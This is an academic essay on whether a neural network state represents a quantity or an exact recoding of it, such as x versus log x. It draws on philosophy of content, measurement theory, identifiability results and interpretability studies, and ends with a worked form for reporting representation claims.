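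Davidson compared this to measuring temperature. Water freezes at 0 in Celsius and 32 in Fahrenheit, but nobody concludes that temperatures aren't real. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he therefore continued to believe in facts about meaning, whereas Quine did not. This is compatible with the view that Williams (2012) attributes to him in *Davidson on reference*, that there is no fact of the matter about what our words refer to, because Davidson treated reference as a theoretical construct, useful only for stating the conditions under which sentences are true. The facts about meaning would then be whatever all the workable schemes have in common. George (2004), in *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents*, quotes Davidson saying that once Quine has freed us from "the myth of meanings", we can ask "what is invariant".

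On this view, s tracks the size of some quantity, and x and log₂ x are two scales for reporting it. We have no more reason to ask which scale the state really represents than to ask whether a mercury column represents Celsius or Fahrenheit.

A weakness of the comparison is that changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves more than taking a logarithm does. In another example, Davidson says that if the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much someone values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 do so equally well. Multiplying the first list by 15 and subtracting 32 gives the second, and the gaps within each list are equal. The logarithms of 1, 2 and 3 have unequal gaps, so if the equal gaps meant something, taking logarithms loses that information.

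A defender of Davidson can answer that the gaps have a meaning only together with particular laws or operations. Physicists could report the natural logarithm u of the absolute temperature T. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, would become pV = nReᵘ and would predict the same pressures. The new law is clumsier, but any experiment that counted against it would also count against the old one. This shows that the logarithmic scale need not be false, but it doesn't show that the choice is as unimportant as the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit, since the logarithm makes some laws longer and others shorter.

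*Measuring the Mental* defends Davidson's analogy but traces much of the indeterminacy in meaning to indeterminacy in what counts as rational. Interpreting a person involves judging which beliefs and desires would make sense of what they do. Nobody interprets a single number in a network by asking whether it is reasonable, so this source of indeterminacy seems not to apply there, which leaves the analogy dependent on the scales alone.

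### Descriptions that are true in the same situations

A simpler reason to think that no fact decides between x and log₂ x is that "x is 4" and "log₂ x is 2" may have the same content. They are true in exactly the same possible situations. On a coarse view of content, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defended, the content of a belief is just the set of possible situations in which it is true. On this view, the two descriptions give the state the same content, just as "sixty minutes" and "an hour" give a journey the same duration.

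Unlike Quine, someone who takes the coarse view can say that the state has a definite content, because the investigator has found one content and described it in two ways. Quine's argument concerns two different things that a word might refer to, such as a rabbit and its ear.

The usual objection is that this makes content too coarse. Mathematical truths hold in every possible situation, so "2 + 2 = 4" would have the same content as the hardest theorem, and anyone who believed one would believe the other. A person can also know that x is 4 without knowing that log₂ x is 2.

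Stalnaker had two replies. One is that such a person is ignorant about language, because they know the value of x but don't know that the sentence "log₂ x is 2" describes it. The other is that people keep their information in separate compartments, so information they can use for one purpose may not be available for another.

The second reply describes language models fairly well. A model might correctly repeat that x is 4 and then give the wrong answer when asked for the logarithm of x. We could say it has the information but can't use it to answer that question, much as a limited reader can't extract everything a state contains. The first reply is less convincing for mathematics, because a student can understand every word of a theorem and still need to be shown that it is true.

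These difficulties all come from people and systems that treat two sentences differently. The state in our example contains one number, so a theory of content has no pair of attitudes to tell apart. The coarse view may therefore be right about s even if it is wrong about human belief.

### Modes of presentation

Gottlob Frege gave the classic argument for finer-grained content. The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus, but an astronomer who doesn't know this could believe that one is bright tonight and deny that the other is. Frege concluded that the two names present the planet in different ways, which philosophers call modes of presentation. Likewise, "4" and "the number whose base-two logarithm is 2" present the same number differently. Perhaps s presents it in only one of these ways, which would be the fact that remains when every test is tied.

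Frege argued that two thoughts differ if a rational person could accept one while rejecting the other. A network could provide similar evidence only if it had at least two states whose values can conflict. Suppose a language model computes one state for a number and another for the number's base-two logarithm, and the number in its prompt is 4. An experimenter changes the first state to the value it would have if the number were 8 and leaves the second alone. If the model then answers "8" when asked for the number and "2" when asked for the logarithm, it has two separate records of the same quantity. Their connections to the words "number" and "logarithm" would be a good reason to describe them differently.

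No such experiment is possible if s is the network's only record of x. A follower of Frege might reply that the logarithmic layout of s is itself a mode of presentation, but the layout is a fact about format, which the investigator has already established. A follower of Stalnaker can accept everything the Fregean says about the network and object only to calling the layout part of the content. Calling it that also has the odd consequence that the slide rule's marks present numbers as logarithms even to a user who has never heard of logarithms.

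### Properties that coincide by necessity

Fodor and others discussed pairs of properties that necessarily occur together, such as being triangular and being trilateral. A closed figure with straight sides has three angles if and only if it has three sides. Yet angles and sides are different things, and it seems possible to think about one without the other. If "triangular" and "trilateral" name different properties, then two representations can apply to the same things in every possible situation and still differ in content.

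One way to find the difference in a physical system is to look at how it detects the property. Suppose one machine counts the corners of a figure and another counts its sides. They always agree on properly drawn triangles, but if a drawing has a gap at one corner, the first machine counts two corners and the second counts three sides. The machines do differ, but we found this by giving them an open figure, where the number of corners no longer determines the number of sides. Once we allow such drawings as inputs, the two variables merely coincide on the original data.

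The same approach doesn't break the tie between x and log₂ x, even if we include zero among the inputs. Zero has no logarithm, so a sensible value of the state for zero might seem to favour x. But we can define a new variable that equals log₂ x for positive numbers and "none" for zero, and this is still an exact recoding of x. The repair resembles the one for the proxy function that takes London to Everest only if Everest exists.

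Fodor himself distinguishes thoughts about coinciding properties by their parts. One needs the concept of hydrogen to think of something as H₂O, but not to think of it as water. Similarly, a thought about the logarithm of x might have a part that stands for x and a part that stands for taking logarithms.

A network's state could have separate parts, with one group of coordinates carrying the number 4 and another carrying the operation the model will apply to it. If replacing only the second group with its value from a prompt about squares changes the answer from 2 to 16, the later layers treat the two parts separately. That would be strong evidence for describing the combined state as a representation of log₂ x. Our state s has no such parts, so on Fodor's approach its content would depend on what causes it, and the causes of s don't distinguish x from log₂ x.

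### Lewis and natural properties

David Lewis thought that the world makes some interpretations better than others. In an example he took from Nelson Goodman, "green" is interpreted as applying to green things until some future date and to blue things afterwards, a property Goodman called grue. Everything anyone has said about emeralds fits this interpretation. Lewis held that being green is a more natural property than being grue, because green things resemble each other in a way that grue things don't. On his view, the correct interpretation of a word is the one that fits our use of it and assigns it the most natural property, so "green" means green.

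Putnam objected that any such constraint on interpretation adds new words to our theory, and these need interpreting too. If we say that words refer to natural properties, someone can reinterpret "natural". Lewis replied that natural properties exist, and limit what our words can mean, whether or not we have a word for them or state the constraint. This will satisfy those who share his view of properties, but to Putnam it assumes the kind of connection between words and the world that he was asking Lewis to explain.

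For a network, the appeal to naturalness helps most in ruling out scrambled recodings. Let f(x) equal x, except that f(7) = 50 and f(50) = 7. This function is invertible, so f(x) is an exact recoding of x, but few researchers would take seriously the idea that a network represents f(x). Lewis's account can explain why, since x is more natural than f(x).

Lewis's view is less helpful with the logarithm, which isn't contrived. If x is the mass of an object, one could argue that mass is more natural because putting two objects together adds their masses but not the logarithms of their masses. But the standard measure of acidity in chemistry is a logarithm. Also, "has a mass of 4 kg" and "has a mass whose base-two logarithm in kilograms is 2" seem to describe the same physical feature on different scales, rather than two properties. Lewis could then say that the state represents the mass, but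 that wouldn't answer Davidson's point about scales.

If x is itself a number, such as a numeral in a prompt, then 4 and 2 are different numbers and there is a real choice between them. Lewis could favour 4 because that is the number in the prompt. But the numeral's meaning would then decide the question, and naturalness would add little.

Lewis also treats naturalness as a feature of the world, not of the network, so measuring weights and activations wouldn't help to find it. Researchers might prefer a substitute they can measure, such as simplicity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn compressed solutions, and suggests that this is why simple descriptions of an algorithm often predict behaviour well. The paper also mentions naturalness as a possible way to exclude contrived interpretations, but warns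 that an account of explanation concerned only with manipulation and control would not justify using it.

Simplicity gives much the same results as naturalness. We can measure it by the length of the shortest program that computes a variable. This length depends on the programming language, but between any two general-purpose languages it differs by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. A recoding that scrambles a million numbers at random needs a very long list in any ordinary language. The logarithm needs only a short definition, and in a language with different basic operations, the program for log₂ x could be shorter than the program for x. Simplicity therefore gives a good reason to ignore almost all invertible functions of x, but only a weak reason to prefer x to its logarithm.

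### The gate that computes AND or OR

Philosophers of computation have used a device much simpler than a network to argue about exact recodings. The device has two input wires and one output wire, each carrying a high or low voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
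| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If high voltage means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If high voltage means 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. Swapping 0 and 1 is an exact recoding, and applying it to all three wires turns one operation into the other without changing any physical fact about the gate.

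Some operations stay the same when we swap which voltage means 0 and which means 1. A device with three inputs whose output agrees with the majority of them computes "majority" under either labeling. As with modular addition, we can't work out which value each state stands for from the operation alone.

Oron Shagrir and Mark Sprevak argue that what a device computes depends partly on what its states represent. On that view, we need to look beyond the gate, perhaps to what it is connected to. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites them and Michael Rescorla for the idea that an independent account of what a system's states represent could narrow down which computations it implements.

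Suppose the gate is part of a car. Each input comes from a sensor that produces a high voltage when a door is closed, and a warning light comes on when the output is low. These surroundings affect what the output means, since a high output would mean that both doors were open if the sensors worked the other way round. But they don't determine whether the gate computes AND or OR. It computes AND if 1 stands for "closed", since the output is then 1 when both doors are closed, and OR if 1 stands for "open", since the output is then 1 when at least one door is open. A door is open exactly when it isn't closed, so the choice between codings now applies to the doors instead of the voltages.

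The light's purpose doesn't settle whether the gate computes AND or OR. We can say that the light exists to warn the driver of an open door, which favours OR, but an engineer could say with equal accuracy that it exists to go out when both doors are closed, which favours AND. The system's surroundings give us a better reason to choose if they include symbols that already have a meaning. If a high output makes a display print "1", users will read it as one, and the gate computes AND for them. Numerals in a language model's input and output also give us a reason to say that a state stands for x and not for some multiple of x.

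Joe Dewhurst thinks we can identify a computation by its physical pattern of inputs and outputs, without referring to content, so the gate performs one computation, and "AND" and "OR" are labels that we add. On this view, a gate that runs on voltages and one that runs on water pressure perform different computations, because their physical patterns differ. Nir Fresco and Marcin Miłkowski reply that someone with Dewhurst's general approach can still say that electrical and hydraulic devices perform the same computation. Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf argue that a system's physical workings often don't determine which function it computes, and that researchers should be careful when they claim that a group of neurons computes a particular one.

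Dewhurst's position has a lot in its favour when a recoding inside a network is exact. The later layers perform one operation on s. "Adding logarithms" and "multiplying numbers" may be two labels for it, and we can describe everything that happens without choosing between them. His opponents can fairly answer that this description leaves out what the computation is about, which researchers often want to know. But the example of the doors suggests that specifying what the states are about may still not determine whether they represent a variable or a recoding of it.

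### Content that depends on the explanation

If the facts allow two descriptions, an investigator can choose the one that better suits the question. Frances Egan has developed a version of this view for cognitive science. She distinguishes the mathematical content of a process, the function it computes, from its cognitive content, which concerns things in the organism's surroundings. For example, an early stage of vision might compute how quickly brightness changes across an image, which is its mathematical content. Scientists also say that this stage represents the edges of objects, which explains how computing the function helps the animal see. Egan considers this second description a gloss that scientists choose partly to suit what they want to explain. The same process might deserve a different gloss in a different environment.

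Her distinction lets us accept both x and log₂ x as descriptions of the same state. If a model's errors grow in proportion to the numbers involved, describing the state as a logarithm gives the shortest explanation. When we explain how the model counts dots, it is more natural to say that the state represents the number of dots.

The AND or OR gate is a problem for this view because the gate's mathematical content is in doubt. To say that a process computes a function, we first have to assign numbers to its physical states, and different assignments give different functions.

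In an artificial network, Egan could reply that the activations already are numbers. Since s is 2 when x is 4, the mathematical content would be log₂ x. This answer is definite, but perhaps too specific. If the next layer multiplies s by a weight, an engineer can double s and halve the weight without changing what the network does. The state would then contain 2 log₂ x, so its mathematical content would have changed, but it would be strange to say that the network now represents something different.

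Harding starts with experimental tests instead of a theory of content. She describes this approach as a kind of "representational pragmatism", a phrase she takes from Rosa Cao. She also credits Cao with the point that researchers would need a principled way to identify and manipulate representations even if a network's states had no meaning apart from human interpretation. Harding adds that how much evidence we should require before calling something a representation depends on what we want to explain. On a pragmatic view, "represents x" is a good description if researchers can use it to predict and control the network. "Represents log₂ x" is then an equally good description, because it supports the same predictions and interventions, and researchers can use whichever is more convenient.

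Many people will object that what a network represents shouldn't depend on who is asking. The pragmatist has a good reply. Only the choice between tied descriptions depends on the investigator's interests. If s tracks the size of a number, no change in those interests will make it true that s represents the day of the week. But this reply brings the pragmatist close to Davidson, who also allowed interpreters to choose a scheme. The pragmatist adds usefulness as a reason for choosing, though a description's usefulness isn't evidence that its rival is false.

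### Coordinate-free interpretability

An investigator could try to report only what the recodings have in common, instead of choosing between them. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that interpretability tools should give the same result whatever coordinates we use for a network's states. Recoding the states also changes the description of each layer, just as recoding a variable changes the description of an operation on it, so a coordinate-free tool has to find the same structure in the layer under every description.

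Wentworth began with functions on a small set. Suppose a function sends the inputs 1, 2 and 3 to the output 1, and the inputs 4 and 5 to the output 5. However we relabel the inputs and outputs, three inputs will still share one output and two will share another, so no relabelling can turn this into a function that sends four inputs to one output and the fifth to another. Some relabelling does turn one function into another if their groups of inputs that share an output have the same sizes, so these group sizes are the only structure that survives relabelling.

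An AND gate sends three of the four input pairs to one output and the remaining pair to the other. An OR gate also splits them three to one, while an XOR gate sends two pairs to each output. A coordinate-free tool can therefore distinguish AND from XOR but not from OR, which is correct if AND and OR are two descriptions of the same device.

In layers with continuous values, more facts can stay the same under recoding. A layer might take in 512 numbers and produce 512 numbers, yet depend on only 22 numbers computed from that input. No smooth invertible recoding changes that count, and researchers can estimate it from the layer's derivatives. Such a recoding also preserves topology, so it can stretch or bend a circle but can't turn it into a line. Whether a layer represents the days of the week on a circle or along a line therefore doesn't depend on the coordinates.

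In a coordinate-free report on s, we would say that the state distinguishes inputs with different values of x, that its values lie along a line, and which values lie between which others. Quine, Davidson and Stalnaker could all accept this report. Frege, Fodor and Lewis might say that it leaves something out, but they would have to look for it outside s, Frege in a second state, Fodor in the parts of a more complex state, and Lewis in the properties of things in the world.

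The report also leaves out facts that the earlier tests established. It doesn't distinguish linear from logarithmic spacing, although the spacing affects what a simple reader can extract and possibly what the network will learn easily in further training. Wentworth didn't expect full coordinate freedom to be enough. He guessed that low-dimensional summaries would account for a bit less than half of what interpretability needs, and that topology would add a small amount. Full coordinate freedom loses sparsity (having few active connections), for example, because any layer looks sparse in some choice of coordinates.

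He therefore considered allowing fewer recodings, with restrictions based on the structure of the data, the network's random starting values, or the training process. In an image, for example, some pixels are next to each other, and an arbitrary recoding would destroy that relationship. Each restriction lets us report more detail, but we must justify it. If we allow only linear recodings, we can report the logarithmic spacing of s, but we have to explain why a linear change of coordinates is harmless when a logarithm is not.

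## Wording a claim so that it states which recodings remain open

Even if x and log x do equally well on every test, an investigator can still say a good deal about a state, as long as each statement stays true whichever of the two is used. Psychologists and philosophers of science worked out how to check this for measurements, where the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit raises the same problem.

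### Scale types

In 1932, the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee whether we can measure human sensations, such as the loudness of a tone. Its 19 members debated for seven years without agreeing. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, thought their disagreement was about the meaning of "measurement". He proposed sorting scales by how freely we can change their numbers without losing information.

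| Scale | Example | Recodings it admits |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any one-to-one substitution |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any increasing function |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | ax + b, with a positive |
| Ratio | Length in metres | ax, with a positive |

Each scale in the table allows only some of the recodings that the scale above it allows, so its numbers carry more information but also require more evidence. To set up an interval scale, we need a way to check that two differences are equal, and for a ratio scale, that two ratios are equal.

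The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes two types of scale that Stevens added later. An absolute scale, such as a count of objects, allows no recoding. On a logarithmic interval scale, we can raise x to a power and multiply the result by a constant, so x can become 5x².

In measurement theory, a statement is meaningful if every recoding that the scale allows leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. Patrick Suppes gave this definition in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (1959). "60°C is twice as hot as 30°C" is not meaningful, because the same temperatures are 140°F and 86°F, and 140 is only about 1.6 times 86. A meaningful statement can still be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes an example from Roberts, "I weigh more than the elephant in the zoo", which is false in every unit of weight.

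### Two statements about a state

Suppose a probe extracts a number s from a network's state whenever the input contains a positive number x. One investigator reports that s is higher when x is larger, and another reports that s doubles when x doubles.

"Higher for larger numbers" requires only an ordinal scale, since any increasing recoding of s or x preserves the order. A decreasing recoding would make the statement false, and the direction is often arbitrary in a network. If we flip the sign of s and of every weight the next layer applies to it, the output stays the same, so it is safer to say that s either only rises or only falls as the number grows.

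The claim that s doubles when the number x doubles requires s to have a fixed zero point. The claim is true if s = 3x, since s goes from 12 to 24 when x goes from 4 to 8. If we add 5 to s, it goes from 17 to 29 instead, but the network may work equally well. For example, if the next layer computes 2s + 1, we can add 5 to s and replace the 1 with −9, and the layer will produce the same result. So if later layers use s only through weighted sums with adjustable constants, s is on an interval scale at best, and the claim about doubling describes one of many equivalent versions of the network.

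The statement also assumes a scale for the input. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (2025) requires a statement about several scales to stay true when each scale is recoded separately. If we describe the input by log₂ x, doubling that value from 2 to 4 raises x from 4 to 16, so s = 3x quadruples.

Dzhafarov, in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis*, objects that any unambiguous statement that fails this test can pass it once we spell out the constants that depend on the scale. For example, 60°C is twice as far above the freezing point of water as 30°C, and this is also true in Fahrenheit, where the distances are 108 and 54 degrees. Similarly, the distance between s and its value at x = 0 doubles when x doubles, whether s is 3x or 3x + 5. So we can often fix a meaningless statement by adding a reference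 point instead of deleting it.

The scale type an investigator can claim depends on the tests they have run. A classifier that identifies every value correctly supports only a nominal claim, because it treats the values as labels. If a linear reader accurately predicts log x for numbers left out of its training, the investigator can treat s as an interval scale for log x.

### What identifiability theorems establish

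Statisticians face a similar question when they infer hidden variables from data. A model with settings θ is identifiable if different settings never produce the same distribution of data:

p(data; θ₁) = p(data; θ₂) implies θ₁ = θ₂

*Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) notes that in practice the data may determine only some of the settings, or determine them only up to a minor ambiguity such as their scale.

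Suppose two people are talking in a room and two microphones each record a mixture of their voices. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover the voices from the recordings by assuming that they vary independently. In the non-linear version, the recordings are an unknown invertible function of the voices, and independence alone isn't enough to recover them. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) adds an observed variable, such as the time of each recording, and trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of recording and time from pairs with randomised times. The paper proves that the hidden sources are identifiable under its assumptions.

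The sources that nonlinear ICA recovers may be recodings of the originals. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) notes that most identifiability results fix the sources only up to their order and a separate invertible function of each one. If two positive sources a and b are independent at each time, so are a³ and log b. If we replace the sources with these and change the mixing function so that it first undoes the replacement, the recordings stay exactly the same.

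A continuous invertible function of a quantity is either increasing or decreasing. For continuous sources and functions, these theorems therefore determine the order of each source's values, up to reversal. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* adds conditions that leave only linear functions, which also preserve relative spacing.

Causal representation learning applies the same approach to hidden variables that can affect one another. It typically needs observations from several interventions on those variables, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026).

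### A theorem about language models

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about the last state h of a language model, from which the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The model gives each possible next token y the score h·g(y), where g(y) is a list of weights for that token. It turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them.

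The theorem supposes that hidden concepts c, such as topic or sentiment, generate the text. It says that the last state is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of their probabilities, plus a constant:

h(t) ≈ A·[log p(c = cᵢ | t)]ᵢ + b

The square brackets contain one entry for every possible combination of concepts. The main assumptions are:

- The concepts are discrete, and the next token is independent of the earlier text once we know the concepts.
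- The model's predictions equal the true probabilities of the next token.
- The weights g(y) are diverse enough that their differences from one reference token span every dimension of the state.
- The text and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- For the tokens used in the proof, knowing the token alone barely changes the probabilities of the concepts. Given the text, switching between these tokens changes the logarithms of those probabilities by an amount that shrinks towards zero.

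The logarithm comes from the model's last step. When we divide one token's probability by another's, the sum cancels, which leaves

log [p(y | t) / p(y₀ | t)] = h·(g(y) − g(y₀))

The right-hand side is linear in h. If the differences g(y) − g(y₀) span every dimension, we can solve for h. The remaining assumptions connect the left-hand side to the concepts.

This is a reason to say that the last state holds log-probabilities rather than probabilities. But it doesn't help decide whether the network represents a number or its logarithm, because renaming a concept's values doesn't change their probabilities.

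The theorem also doesn't guarantee that we can recover every concept from the state. Twenty yes/no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, far more than the few thousand numbers in a typical state, so A has to discard some information. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with the theorem in simulations and in the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 model families, but the proof covers only the last layer of an ideally trained model.

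*All or None* (2024) compares models that predict exactly the same probabilities. If the last states of two such models have the same number of dimensions and meet the diversity condition, they differ only by an invertible linear map. Without the diversity condition, they can differ by a non-linear distortion.

### Recovering concepts without labels

Other recent studies apply identifiability to methods that search a model's states for concepts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi et al., 2025) uses pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. It treats the change in the state as a linear function of the changes in the concepts, and proves that a suitably sparse solution recovers those changes up to order and scaling. Since changes don't reveal where zero is, the method recovers each concept on an interval scale with an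 unknown sign. If a state held log x linearly, the method would recover log x and not x, but only because it looks for variables that the state holds linearly. Joshi and colleagues add that the method can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the directions researchers add to a model's state to change its behaviour are not identifiable, so successful steering doesn't show that a researcher has found the only direction that would work.

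Some researchers use "identifiable" in a weaker sense. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish statistical identifiability, which means that repeated training runs give consistent representations, from structural identifiability, which means that the representations match an unobserved truth. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts the statistical sense for sparse autoencoders, which re-express a state as a combination of a few learned directions. It does so because researchers can compare training runs with each other but don't have the true concepts to compare them with. Consistency between runs is useful, but it doesn't show whether a direction that every run finds stands for x or log x.

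### How many explanations fit one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a complete account of a network would leave only minor choices open, such as order and scale. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and was trained to compute XOR.

They searched for explanations in two ways. First, they listed every sub-network that computes XOR by itself, then looked for every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates by dividing their activations into 0s and 1s. They found 85 sub-networks with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, about 45,500 in total. Second, they started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched its inner variables perfectly under interchange interventions. Both algorithms they tried fitted, with a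 combined 159 perfect matches in different parts of the network.

The team then trained more networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates.

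These counts exclude the simplest recodings, because Méloux and colleagues ignored swaps of 0 and 1. In another example, one sub-network had four inner neurons and 24 interpretations. We can swap the labels of each inner neuron independently and adjust the gates to match, so including the swaps would give 24 × 2⁴ = 384 interpretations.

However, some of the 24 interpretations differ only slightly. Two of them differ only in whether one neuron computes OR or copies its first input. That neuron's first input is the NAND of the network's two inputs (0 only if both are 1), and its second is their NOR (1 only if both are 0). OR differs from copying only when the NAND is 0 and the NOR is 1, which never happens in normal operation. The two interpretations therefore agree on the data, but an intervention that forced this combination might distinguish them. Other interpretations place the boundary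 between 0 and 1 differently, and choosing between those would take some other kind of evidence.

Méloux and colleagues say that several explanations may serve equally well if researchers want to predict or control a network, and that it helps to state that aim openly. If researchers want a unique explanation, they say, the current criteria are not strict enough. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't leave just one in their experiments, and they suggest stricter causal criteria or combining several kinds of evidence. They also allow that uniqueness may be unattainable, as with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

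The experiments used toy networks, so the counts don't carry over to language models. But the problem persisted in a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid sub-networks. The team reasonably asks anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale to show why.

### A form for reporting a claim

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) reports that researchers rarely state the assumptions behind such claims. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the sample doesn't show how common the omission is. A second audit covered 30 papers, but its two coders saw little more than titles and abstracts. The paper's main point,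 which doesn't depend on these counts, is that an experiment can show that a change to a network had an effect without showing why that effect supports one mechanism over another.

Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, how the evidence is supposed to establish it, what it assumes, how at least one assumption fared under a test, and what would follow if an assumption failed. Joshi and colleagues want authors to state the quantity they are estimating, the interventions the claim covers, and the equivalence class, meaning the set of hypotheses that the evidence can't tell apart. For claims about what a state represents, six entries cover most of this:

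- Place: where in the network the state is.
- Variable: the name the investigator has chosen for what the state tracks.
- Readers allowed: which probes could extract the variable, and how well they did.
- Interventions made: what the investigator changed, and what happened.
- Inputs covered: the range of inputs, and what varied among them.
- Recodings not excluded: the other variables that would pass the same tests.

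The form includes entries for readers, interventions and inputs because they determine the last entry, the list of open recodings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that identifiability depends on the queries researchers make and the explanations they consider, as well as on the network. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Better tests may later shorten the list, but exact recodings of the variable will stay on it unless something besides the data rules them out.

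### The form filled in

Imagine a network that sees a picture of x dots and answers whether there are more than some given number. In its sixth layer, an investigator finds a direction along which the state's position is

s = 3 + 0.5 log₂ x

This makes s an affine function of log x, meaning a multiple of it plus a constant. The completed form might look like this:

| Entry | Report |
|---|---|
| Place | Position s along one direction in layer 6 |
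| Variable | The number of dots, x |
| Readers allowed | Linear functions of s, which explain 100% of the variance of log₂ x and 76% of the variance of x |
| Interventions made | Swapping s between pictures, after which 97% of answers matched the swapped number |
| Inputs covered | Pictures of 1 to 1,000 dots, equally often, with every dot the same size |
| Recodings not excluded | As content, any invertible function of x, including log x; on these inputs, also the total area of the dots. As format, any change to the unit or zero point of s |

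The investigator could write, "In pictures of up to 1,000 equal dots, s tracks the number of dots, or a recoding of it, on a logarithmic scale, and the network uses s to compare numbers."

The phrase "logarithmic spacing" also leaves some recodings open. Since log₂(x²) = 2 log₂ x, we can write s = 3 + 0.25 log₂(x²), so s is spaced logarithmically for the square of the number of dots too. The number of dots in the picture is on an absolute scale, but that doesn't put the state on an absolute scale.

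If we take a picture of 100 dots and increase s by 0.5, the distance between its values for 4 and 8 dots, the network should answer as it does for 200 dots, because s is about 6.32 for 100 dots and 6.82 for 200. This prediction depends only on pictures and equal distances along s, so it is the same under every open recoding, whether we call the variable x, log x or total area, and whichever unit and zero point we choose for s. It could still be wrong, for example if the later layers respond differently to states shifted this way.

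By contrast, the completed form doesn't support the prediction that doubling the represented value will make the network treat 8 dots as 16, because it allows the value to be x, log₂ x or s. The prediction holds if the value is x. If it is log₂ x, doubling takes it from 3 to 6, and the network should treat the picture as one of 64 dots. If it is s itself, doubling takes it from 4.5 to 9, which corresponds to 4,096 dots, well outside the tested range.

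A reader of a claim in this form also knows not to predict that 100 large dots will produce the same s as 100 small ones, since s might track the dots' total area. Repeating the tests with dots of different sizes would show whether it does.
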